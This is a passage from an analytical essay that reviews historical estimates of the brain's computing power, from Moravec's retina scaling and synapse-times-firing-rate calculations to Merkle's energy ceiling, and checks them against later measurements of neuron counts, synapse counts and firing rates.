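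He gave the example of one neuron with 10,000 synapses, which might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each, or 2,500 in total. If he had counted only synapses, it would have taken 200 of the small neurons to match the large one. So he was giving some weight to both neurons and synapses, but he didn't say how much.

Moravec also named two ways his method could go wrong. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate for the brain too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution was less constrained there and may have found better designs, which would make the estimate too low. He did not try to estimate the size of either effect.

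His case against counting neurons is stronger than his case for using volume instead. If a large neuron can do the work of many small ones, the number of neurons is a poor measure of computation, but that doesn't mean every cubic millimetre computes equally. Each part of the brain evolved to meet the demands of its own task, and some of the volume carries signals over long distances with little processing.

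The choice between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume matters a great deal because of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. According to Carlsmith, it has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but only about 10% of its volume and mass. The cerebellum would therefore account for about four-fifths of the brain's computing in an estimate scaled by neuron count, but only about a tenth in one scaled by volume.

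Volume seems closer to the truth here. Most of the cerebellum's neurons have comparatively few synapses each, and Carlsmith reports that it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. He also notes that a very small number of people have no cerebellum, and in some reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all. Others have severe impairments, and movement can suffer too. Still, the mild cases make it hard to believe that the cerebellum provides four-fifths of human thinking power.

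### Checks from chess and computer memory

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his total. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec reckoned that its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue applied about the same computing power to the game and would be expected to play about equally well, as they did. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, added that hardly anyone else could match that efficiency.

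But Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his own estimate of the brain's, then judged that the result sounded reasonable. An estimate of 10^13 operations per second would have given about a third, and 10^15 would have given about 1/300. Neither seems less reasonable than one thirtieth.

People can also be extremely inefficient at artificial tasks. Moravec's paper puts a person's general ability to calculate at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one operation per second. That is less than one part in 10^14 of his total for the brain. Their efficiency at chess could be almost anywhere above that. In 1991 Moravec judged the average computer to be about equal to people at chess, when most AI researchers had machines of roughly 1 MIPS. Kasparov's brain was presumably not three million times more powerful than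 an ordinary player's.

Kasparov and Deep Blue played at about the same strength, but this does not imply equal computing, because the machine searched enormous numbers of move sequences and a person considers very few. If Kasparov had played in the same way as Deep Blue, the comparison could have set a minimum for the brain's processing power. The measured retina and Moravec's 10^9 give about 4×10^12 operations per second for the whole brain, which would then be implausibly low, since Kasparov would have had to use three-quarters of his brain as efficiently as purpose-built chess chips.

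Moravec's other check compared processing speed with memory. He observed that computers had tended throughout their history to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so that a machine could run through its whole memory in about a second. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. With 100 million MIPS, the brain would have the same ratio.

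Sandberg agreed that modelling experience seemed to support one byte per synapse. The ratio of memory to speed varies more than the match suggests. Moravec gave the example of several Apple Macintosh computers, all running at half a MIPS. The original had an eighth of a megabyte, or a quarter of a megabyte per MIPS, while the last had four megabytes, or eight per MIPS. He called the last one "intolerably slow", though Apple sold it. If the brain's ratio could lie anywhere in that range, the brain could perform anywhere from about 10^13 to 4×10^14 operations per second. Moravec also noted that video processors are far faster relative to their memory, and time-lapse security cameras far slower.

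He recognised that ordinary computers cluster around one second because people want machines that respond at a human pace, and buy memory and speed to suit. This doesn't explain why a brain should have the same ratio. A conventional computer moves data between its memory and a processor, whereas a synapse both stores information and passes signals on. For a brain with one byte per synapse, a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS means one operation per synapse per second. The check therefore multiplies a count of synapses by an assumed rate, which is based on what computer customers choose to buy.

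### Starting from other parts of the brain

A better test of the scale factor starts from a different piece of neural tissue. Moravec partly did this in a 2000 essay on the website Edge. He described the visual cortex, which further processes the retina's output, as ten billion neurons that continually assess the possible orientations and colours at every point in an image. Efficient vision programs need over 100 calculations for each similar assessment. If each neuron makes ten assessments a second, matching the visual cortex takes 10^13 calculations per second, and matching a brain with ten times as many neurons takes 10^14.

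The size of the retina doesn't affect that calculation, which assumes that one cortical neuron is equivalent to one edge detector. This gives each cortical neuron 1,000 calculations per second, compared with ten for each neuron in the retina. Moravec also had to assume that neurons elsewhere in the brain do about as much computation as those in the visual system, though he admitted that most of the brain remained mysterious.

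Hearing provides a more independent comparison. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues built working simulations of regions of the human auditory system. Carlsmith reports that in 2005 Kurzweil used Watts's work on locating sounds to estimate about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. This estimate started from a different sense and relied on programs built by different engineers, so its agreement with Moravec's supports his figure more strongly than the chess or memory checks do.

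The agreement still isn't strong confirmation. Kurzweil also had to scale up from a small, specialised region to the whole brain, and locating sounds may be unusually demanding. Owl neurons that locate sounds can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, about a hundredth of the length of a nerve pulse. Few other parts of the brain are likely to need such precision. The agreement also depends on Moravec's mistaken size for the retina. With the measured size, his retinal estimate of 10^9 gives a whole-brain total about 20 times lower than the estimate from hearing, although Merkle's 10^10 gives one within a factor of three.

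Kurzweil based another estimate on a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum. The simulation represented 10,000 neurons and needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied the figure per neuron by 10^11 neurons and got 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling by volume would have given a higher total. At 10,000 calculations each, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons need about 7×10^14 per second, and if the cerebellum is a tenth of the brain by volume, the whole brain needs about 7×10^15.

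The choice of starting tissue affects the estimate even more than the basis of comparison. Scaled by neuron count to a brain of 10^11 neurons, Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 operations per second and the cerebellum simulation gives 10^15. The thousandfold difference could mean that cerebellar neurons do more useful work than retinal ones, or equally that the Texas programmers simulated neurons in more detail than Moravec thought necessary.

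## Multiplying synapses by firing rates

Most of the other estimates from the period left the retina aside and counted signals between neurons throughout the brain. Their authors all used some version of one formula:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per synaptic event

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of synapses in the brain. Each pulse reaches all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. For example, a neuron that sends signals through 1,000 synapses and fires five times a second causes 5,000 events per second. The last factor converts events into computer operations, and most forecasters set it to one without much argument.

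Each synapse joins two neurons, so a count of synapses per neuron has to include only the incoming ones or only the outgoing ones. Counting both would double the total.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of how someone might copy a human brain in software, describes this kind of multiplication as the most common way to estimate the brain's computing capacity. It was common because a forecaster could take the first three numbers from a textbook and finish the calculation in one line.

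### Ten calculations

Merkle's 1989 calculation was the shortest. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by an average of 10 pulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. He took both inputs from *Principles of Neural Science*, a standard textbook by Eric Kandel and James Schwartz.

The chip designer Carver Mead published the same total, 10^16, a year later. Carlsmith quotes him as assuming 10^16 synapses, with a pulse arriving at each about ten times a second. Those inputs give 10^17, and Carlsmith noted that something in the passage had to be wrong. The synapse count is more likely to be the mistake, since with 10^15 synapses Mead's inputs and total would both match Merkle's.

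In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second. He counted each event as one bit and got 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers worked on 64-bit numbers, and concluded that the brain was equivalent to about one trillion FLOP/s (the quotient is closer to 1.6 trillion). Nagle had reached the same estimate in 1990 by applying the same conversion to Moravec's figure. Dividing by 64 is hard to justify, because a program that adds up a neuron's inputs would ordinarily need one addition for each input, even if each input is only one bit.

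Sandberg and Bostrom's table also lists a 1996 estimate by Malickas, who used 10^11 neurons, 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and 100 to 1,000 pulses per second. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18.

In 1997, Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated the whole brain's processing power. According to Carlsmith, he assumed 2.4×10^14 synapses "in each cortex of the brain" and a firing rate of 7.5 Hz, the middle of a range from 5 to 10. This gives 1.8×10^15 synaptic events per second, or 3.6×10^15 if "each cortex" means each half of the brain. In 2010 he put the brain's total at 240 trillion synapses, which favours the lower figure.

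People made the same calculation informally on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed copying minds into computers. Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, assumed 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, up to 1,000 events per second at each synapse and 100 computer operations per event, for a total of 10^20 operations per second. Witham (1997), in *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, multiplied 10^13 synapses by 100 calculations per second and got 10^15 calculations per second. He was reconstructing a calculation he remembered making in the late 1970s, and another list member had just said he had got the same result from the same calculation.

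In the 1998 commentary to which Hanson also contributed, Anders Sandberg instead counted links between columns of neurons in the cortex. Each column contained about 100 neurons and represented a single unit of thought. With 10^8 columns, each connected to 1% of the others, or 10^6 columns, there are 10^14 links. At 100 pulses per second per link and one instruction per pulse, the total is 10^16 instructions per second.

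Sandberg started from 30 billion cortical cells and divided by 100 to get 3×10^8 columns, which he rounded to 10^8. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so rounding the columns down threefold lowered his answer ninefold. Without the rounding, he would have had 9×10^14 links and 9×10^16 instructions per second.

Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 Hz and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which he gave as 10^17, the nearest power of ten. He treated each bit as one operation, so a synaptic event counts as five operations in his estimate and 1/64 of an operation in Freitas's, a 320-fold difference.

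Bostrom wrote that the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. If a hundred neurons carry the same signal, a machine may need to compute it only once.

For *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which gave 2×10^16 calculations per second. He gave the same figure in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, as "20 million billion calculations per second". *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* implies about the same number, 1.9×10^16, by describing a Ricoh chip that computed 128 million connections per second as 150 million times slower than the brain. He didn't mean the figure to be exact, since in the Edge talk he also gave ten billion human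 minds a combined 10^26 calculations per second, which is only 10^16 each.

| Author and year | Synapses | Pulses per second | Operations per event | Product of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^17 (printed as 10^16) |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^10 × 1,000 | 10 | 1 bit | 10^14 bits (given as about 10^12 FLOP/s) |
| Malickas, 1996 | 10^11 × 100 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 | 10^15 to 10^18 |
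| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 2.4×10^14 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.8×10^15 |
| Leitl, 1997 | 10^11 × 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^20 |
| Witham, 1997 | 10^13 | 100 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^14 links | 100 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^11 × 5,000 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5×10^17 (printed as 10^17) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^11 × 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 |

Mistakes also got into the later literature. Sandberg and Bostrom's table includes an undated estimate by someone named Seitz, which assumes 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 "shared" synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 40 Hz. The table lists the result as 2×10^12 operations per second, but the lowest inputs give 2×10^16, ten thousand times as much, even if "shared" means that the 20,000 counts every synapse twice.

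### How many neurons

Malickas, Leitl, Bostrom and Kurzweil all used 100 billion neurons, but nobody seems to have counted them. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, recalls asking several prominent colleagues whether they knew who had counted them. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces published figures from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. The literature settled on 100 billion around 1991, but Goriely found no study supporting that number.

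Herculano-Houzel's group published an actual count of the brain's neurons in 2009. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, breaks brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei with a marker for neurons, count them in small samples and scale up to the whole volume. Four men's brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons, and 86 billion soon replaced 100 billion as the usual figure.

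Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, argued that four brains were too few to justify such a precise figure. He worked out the four counts from the published statistics, and they ranged from 79 to 95 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average man runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same method on five elderly women. It got an average of 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion that barely overlaps the one for men.

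The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would bring it to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The brain with the most neurons was the second lightest, and the one with the fewest was the second heaviest. The women were also older, although researchers now believe the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. Goriely thought the two research groups might have made different systematic errors without knowing it.

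Roberto Lent, whose group had studied the women's brains, replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He defended the figure, stressed how difficult it is to obtain and study human brains after death, and advised people to use neuron counts cautiously. Another technique also provides some support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes counts in four Danish brains, made with microscope samples that keep the tissue's structure intact, and concludes that the 2009 results, excluding the cerebellum, fell within the normal range.

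Goriely is right that nine brains are too few to settle the average number of neurons, but the uncertainty hardly matters for a forecast. The lowest count among the nine was 62 billion, and using it instead of 100 billion would lower an estimate by less than 40%. Freitas and Witham each used 10 billion, which is a bigger error and closer to the number in the cortex alone, about 16 billion.

Some writers doubt that forecasters should count the whole brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that much of it regulates the body or coordinates movement, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. It suggests that the parts essential to having a mind might need only a tenth of the computing, or less. Carlsmith cites similar evidence from a study of patients who had a hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures. Of the 53 patients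 with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. But he expects that some human tasks need most of the brain, and he finds it unlikely that evolution would have kept large regions that use a lot of energy and do nothing necessary. He also doubts that leaving out the dispensable parts would change a total by a factor of ten. A machine that only has to hold a conversation may need less computing than one that has to do everything a person can.

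### How many synapses

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they begin to decay soon after death. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the whole brain's total at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). The best figure is Tang and colleagues' 2001 estimate of 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%, in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

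Dividing the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses by its 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000 synapses per neuron. That average is too high for the rest of the brain, where most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses. Applying it to all 86 billion neurons would give 8.6×10^14 synapses, more than five times as many as the neocortex has. It is therefore safer to start from the total number of synapses, as Merkle did, than to estimate the number of neurons and the synapses per neuron separately.

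By these measurements, Merkle's 10^15 is at the top of the plausible range, and Bostrom's 5×10^14 and Sarpeshkar's 2.4×10^14 are inside it. Kurzweil's 10^14 is at the bottom, lower than the estimate for the neocortex alone. The 10^13 given by Freitas and Witham is at least ten times too low, and Mead's printed 10^16 is ten times too high.

The measurements also show that columns cannot be connected as densely as Sandberg supposed. Each link between two columns needs at least one synapse, so his unrounded figure of 9×10^14 links would require more than five times as many synapses as the neocortex contains. Rounding the number of columns down happened to reduce the number of links to a physically possible level.

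### How often neurons fire

The forecasters' firing rates were much further from the measurements. Some neurons can briefly fire very fast. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human, monkey and mouse cortex in which one fast-firing type reached an average maximum of 338 Hz. But most neurons in living animals fire between once every 100 seconds and ten times a second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives typical human averages of 0.5 to 4 Hz in the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 Hz or more while a person does a task.

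Even these averages may be too high. An electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, and Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings therefore overlook large numbers of nearly silent neurons. By one estimate, these make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex. Other types of neuron, including the large output cells of the cerebellum, are active most of the time, so the same correction doesn't apply everywhere.

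Peter Lennie avoided this problem in 2003 by calculating how many pulses the cortex's energy supply could support. He got an average of 0.16 Hz, about one pulse every six seconds. Even when he deliberately underestimated the energy each pulse uses, the average rose only to 0.94 Hz. He calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses. By the same calculation, a cortex that averaged Bostrom's 100 Hz would use roughly eight times as much energy as the whole body.

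Lennie's result depends on estimates of how much energy each pulse uses, and not all neuroscientists accept such low rates. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. Carlsmith gave the most weight to the energy evidence and settled on 0.1 to 1 Hz. He thought 100 Hz was too high but did not rule out 10 Hz, which would mean that Lennie's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

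Several forecasters may have chosen 100 or 200 pulses a second because they confused how often a synapse receives a pulse with how quickly it can respond to one. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil based a similar total on a "reset time" of five milliseconds. A synapse that resets in five milliseconds can handle at most 200 pulses a second, the rate he used in 1999, but it may receive far fewer. Bostrom likewise explained that his 100 Hz corresponded to simulating the brain in steps of 10 milliseconds.

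One defense of a high rate is that a simple simulation recalculates every synapse at every step, even if no pulse has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and steps of one millisecond, it performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Bostrom noted that steps this short would multiply his own estimate by ten, but he didn't raise it because he thought his other inputs were already too high. Carlsmith treats the wasted updates as an engineering problem, since a better-designed machine could update a synapse only when a pulse arrives. If he is right, the larger totals reflect an inefficient program, and the brain itself handles far fewer events.

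### The formula with measured inputs

Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 Hz and got 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did a similar calculation in *Brain performance in FLOPS*. It used a narrower range of synapse counts (1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14) and a slightly wider range of firing rates (0.1 to 2 Hz), and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14. The next table adds calculations for the neocortex alone and one that combines the highest synapse count with the highest of the typical average firing rates in humans.

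| Inputs | Synapses | Average rate (Hz) | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest synapses, lowest rate | 10^14 | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| AI Impacts, low | 1.8×10^14 | 0.1 | 1.8×10^13 |
| Neocortex, Lennie's main estimate | 1.64×10^14 | 0.16 | 2.6×10^13 |
| Neocortex, Lennie's generous estimate | 1.64×10^14 | 0.94 | 1.5×10^14 |
| AI Impacts, high | 3.2×10^14 | 2 | 6.4×10^14 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |
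| Most synapses, highest typical recorded rate | 10^15 | 4 | 4×10^15 |

Counting one operation per event gives an estimate of 10^13 to 4×10^15 operations per second for the brain. The upper figure combines the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate, and nothing suggests that both are right. The middle of the range is around 10^14, which Moravec had reached in 1998 by a different method.

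Kurzweil's 2×10^16 is five times the top of the range, and Bostrom's unrounded product is about sixty times the top. Merkle's 10^16 is only two and a half times the top, and would be acceptable to someone who believed that the brain has 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 10 Hz. Kurzweil's calculation gives 10^14 if only the firing rate is changed, to 1 Hz.

Freitas's 10^14 bits per second and Witham's 10^15 operations fall inside the range because their errors partly cancelled. Both men assumed far too few synapses and a firing rate that was probably far too high. Sarpeshkar's calculation is the best of the ten. His synapse count agrees well with later work, and his rate of 7.5 Hz, though still high, is much closer than 100 Hz to the recorded rates.

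All these calculations multiply the average number of synapses per neuron by the average firing rate, which is accurate only if busy neurons have about as many synapses as quiet ones. For example, if one neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires four times a second, and another has 1,000 synapses and never fires, together they cause 40,000 synaptic events per second. Multiplying the averages, 5,500 synapses and 2 Hz, gives only 22,000 for the two neurons. If the silent neuron had more synapses than the active one, the estimate would be too high.

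A more careful calculation treats different kinds of neurons separately. Carlsmith reports that Martins and colleagues did this for several brain regions in 2012 and got 4.3×10^15 events per second, just above the highest figure in the table. The extra detail doesn't necessarily lower the total, and the calculation still requires knowing how fast each kind of neuron fires.

### Why so many authors got similar answers

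Merkle, Mead and Sandberg each published an estimate of 10^16, and Kurzweil published one of 2 × 10^16. Sandberg and Bostrom's table also lists an estimate of 10^16 that Dix calculated in 2005. A reader who found these five estimates separately might think they confirmed one another.

Their inputs differed more than their totals. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 pulses per second, while Dix multiplied 10^14 by 100. They got the same answer because the tenfold difference in synapse count cancelled the tenfold difference in firing rate.

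These estimates were likely to agree somewhat even if they were wrong. Writers of the time usually chose 10^10 or 10^11 neurons, 1,000 or 10,000 synapses per neuron, and a firing rate of 10 or 100 Hz. Of the eight possible combinations, one gives a product of 10^14, three give 10^15, three give 10^16 and one gives 10^17. Choosing each value by coin toss would therefore give 10^15 or 10^16 three times out of four.

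The forecasters also drew on the same few figures. Four of the ten calculations start from an estimate of 100 billion neurons, which was not based on an actual count. Merkle took his synapse count from a textbook, and three decades later Carlsmith used the 2013 edition of the same book as one of his sources for a modern range. Carlsmith warns that estimates of this kind are strongly correlated, because a mistake in the basic approach would affect all of them.

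This method might give an estimate that is too high or too low. If Bostrom was right that large pools of neurons often carry a single message together, counting every event overstates the useful work. The count would understate it if a synapse or a neuron does something more complicated than add up pulses. Forecasters learn little from another synapse count, because repeating the multiplication with better numbers cannot settle these questions.

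The estimates vary widely depending on which parts of the brain are counted. In 2002 Paul Thagard suggested that the brain's processors might be its proteins, as many as 10^17 of them. Sandberg and Bostrom list his result as 10^23 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith gives it as 10^21. Tuszynski counted the switching of microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells, and the 2008 table lists his total as 10^28. His arithmetic is the same as Kurzweil's, but his answer is about 500 billion times larger because he counted a different part of the brain. AI Impacts found that some of the table's entries did not look credible even at first glance, and few neuroscientists believe that thinking depends on microtubules switching.

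## Dividing the brain's energy by the cost of a nerve impulse

Unlike the synapse-count formula, the energy method sets a maximum for the estimate, because every nerve impulse uses some of the brain's supply of roughly 20 watts. Merkle devoted most of his 1989 article to this method.

He measured impulses by the distance they travel. He noted that as logic gates got faster and smaller, carrying signals between them was becoming a major problem for chip designers, and he thought that moving signals might limit a brain too. So he estimated the total distance, in millimetres, that all the brain's impulses could travel in one second, and then converted that distance into synaptic events.

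### How an insulated fibre carries an impulse

The membrane of a nerve fibre works as a capacitor, storing electric charge across a thin insulating layer. Pumps in the membrane push out the sodium that each impulse lets in, and this pumping uses most of the energy. The more capacitance an impulse has to charge, the more sodium enters and the more energy the pumps use to remove it.

Many long fibres are wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that neighbouring cells produce. *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* explains that the sheath reduces current leakage and, more importantly, lowers the fibre's capacitance, so that less sodium has to enter. About once every millimetre, a short bare gap called a node of Ranvier interrupts the sheath. Sodium enters only at these gaps, which renews the impulse at each one, and the impulse in effect jumps from one gap to the next. The cells that make the sheath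 use energy to maintain their own resting voltage, which offsets some of the energy saved.

### From a capacitor to a ceiling

Merkle treated one gap in the fibre's insulation and the insulated millimetre beside it as a single capacitor. Nerve membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so a gap with 30 square micrometres of membrane has a capacitance of 3×10^-13 farad. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long as the gap but has 1/250 of the capacitance per unit of area, so its capacitance is twice the gap's, or 6×10^-13 farad. The total is 9×10^-13 farad.

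For the voltage he used 0.11 volt. The resting voltage supplies 0.06 of this, and the higher concentration of sodium outside pushes the ions inward as strongly as another 0.05 volt would. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage:

½ × 9×10^-13 farad × (0.11 volt)² = about 5×10^-15 joule

Merkle took the brain's power consumption to be 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of the energy does no useful computing. A watt is one joule per second, so:

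10 watts ÷ 5×10^-15 joule per jump = 2×10^15 jumps per second

Each jump covers about a millimetre. All the impulses in the brain could therefore travel a combined two billion kilometres per second at most.

Merkle needed the average distance between synapses to convert jumps into synaptic events. He said neuroscience texts did not normally give this distance, so he estimated it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That is one synapse per millimetre, so one jump equals one synaptic event. The ceiling is therefore 2×10^15 synaptic events per second.

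The energy ceiling of 2×10^15 events a second is only a fifth of the 10^16 that Merkle got by counting synapses, so if the ceiling is right, the synapse-based estimate is too high. Merkle called the energy figure "only slightly smaller" and kept 10^16 as the top of his final range. He allowed that the ceiling might be wrong by up to a factor of ten, which would make the two figures compatible, but a ceiling that uncertain could not test his synapse-based estimate.

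### Errors in both directions

Merkle wanted any error to make the ceiling too high, so that the true number of jumps would lie below it. Several of his simplifications do this. He chose a fibre that uses less energy per millimetre than thicker or bare fibres, and he left out other sources of heat.

Merkle also estimated the energy of a jump as the energy stored in the capacitor, which is less than the pumps use. A pump uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions it removes. Charging 9×10^-13 farad to 0.11 volt takes about 620,000 sodium ions, and removing them takes about 200,000 molecules of ATP. Carlsmith quotes a calculation by Sarpeshkar that implies about 8.6×10^-20 joule per molecule. At that rate, a jump uses about 1.8×10^-14 joule, more than three times Merkle's figure.

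Impulses in insulated fibres also use far less than 10 watts. *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases* estimates that they account for under 1% of the energy used by white matter, the tissue that consists largely of insulated fibres. Even 1% of the whole brain's 25 watts would power only 5×10^13 jumps a second, using Merkle's figure for the energy per jump.

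Other choices make the ceiling too low. A strict maximum should use the entire supply, and 25 watts would give 5×10^15 jumps. Merkle's gap, which he called relatively small, is 2 micrometres long with 30 square micrometres of membrane, so it belongs to a fibre almost 5 micrometres thick. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses an average thickness of only 0.3 micrometres for fibres inside the human cortex. A gap 1 micrometre long on a fibre 1 micrometre thick would have about 3 square micrometres of membrane, a tenth of what Merkle assumed, and could take much less energy to charge.

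The calculation also misses any computing that neurons do without impulses. Carlsmith notes that some neurons in the early stages of sensory processing release transmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage, so a limit on impulses doesn't limit how much those neurons can compute.

Biologists were slow to study in detail how much energy a nerve impulse uses as it jumps along an insulated fibre. In *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2011) expressed surprise that nobody had directly estimated this energy, and simulated a 3-centimetre length of human nerve to estimate it. Merkle had attempted a rough estimate in his newsletter article 22 years earlier.

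### One synapse per millimetre

The weakest step is the conversion to synaptic events. Merkle counted the synapses a single signal crosses as it passes through a chain of neurons, which includes only one synapse per neuron. But each impulse travels down all the branches of a fibre and reaches thousands of synapses. He estimated how far a signal travels from one neuron to the next, which is very different from the spacing of synapses along a fibre.

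Lennie's figures for the human cortex give the average neuron 100 millimetres of fibre within the cortex and 17,500 synapses, or one synapse every 5.7 micrometres. The spacing is similar in rodents. Attwell and Laughlin, in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), assumed 40 millimetres of fibre and about 8,000 synapses for each neuron, or one every 5 micrometres.

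These are averages calculated from total lengths and counts, and Lennie's leaves out the long insulated stretches of fibre that leave the cortex and return to it. Including them would increase the average distance between synapses, but it would still be far less than a millimetre, because a neuron with 17,500 synapses would need 17.5 metres of fibre to average one per millimetre.

If the energy per jump stays at Merkle's figure and only the spacing changes, the ceiling rises 175-fold, to 3.5×10^17 synaptic events per second. It would then no longer rule out any of the main estimates of the period, including Bostrom's before rounding.

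But this calculation combines the energy used by an insulated fibre with the spacing of synapses along fibres that are mostly bare. A millimetre of bare fibre 0.3 micrometres thick has about 940 square micrometres of membrane. By Merkle's formula, charging it takes 5.7×10^-14 joule, over ten times as much as his insulated fibre. Divided among 175 synapses, that is 3.3×10^-16 joule each, so 10 watts would power 3×10^16 events per second. Insulating these fibres might not save much energy. Lennie cites a computer model in which an impulse travelling 100 millimetres used 76% as much energy in an insulated fibre as in a bare one.

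The distance impulses travel in the brain is well within Merkle's ceiling by this test. If the neocortex's 19 billion neurons fire at Lennie's average rate of 0.16 Hz and each impulse covers 100 millimetres of fibre, the impulses travel about 3×10^11 millimetres per second in total. The long connections and the rest of the brain would add to this, but the total would have to grow more than 6,000-fold to reach Merkle's 2×10^15. His argument puts an upper bound on how far impulses travel, but not on synaptic events, because he badly underestimated how many synapses an impulse reaches on the way.

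### Adding the cost of the synapses

The corrected figure of 3×10^16 is still too high, because it includes only the energy used to carry an impulse along the fibre. Synapses also use energy. When transmitter reaches the receiving cell, it opens channels that let in more ions, which the cell then has to pump out.

Attwell and Laughlin worked out a full energy budget for grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses. They estimated how many ions move when a typical rodent neuron fires once, and how much ATP it takes to move them back. They multiplied that amount of ATP by a firing rate of 4 Hz and added the ATP needed to maintain the cells' resting voltage. With an allowance for basic upkeep, their total came to about 40 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, within the measured range of 33 to 50. This agreement was good evidence that they had not missed any major use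 of energy, although errors in individual items could still have cancelled out.

At least one figure in Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget, the amount of sodium that enters a nerve fibre during an impulse, was wrong. Potassium flows out of the fibre while sodium is still flowing in, so extra sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that four times the theoretical minimum enters, based on experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Later recordings from mammals showed much less overlap between the two flows. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24 for cortical cells. This reduced the estimated energy for impulses by 69% and for signalling as a whole by 32%.

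| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin, 2001 | Howarth and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

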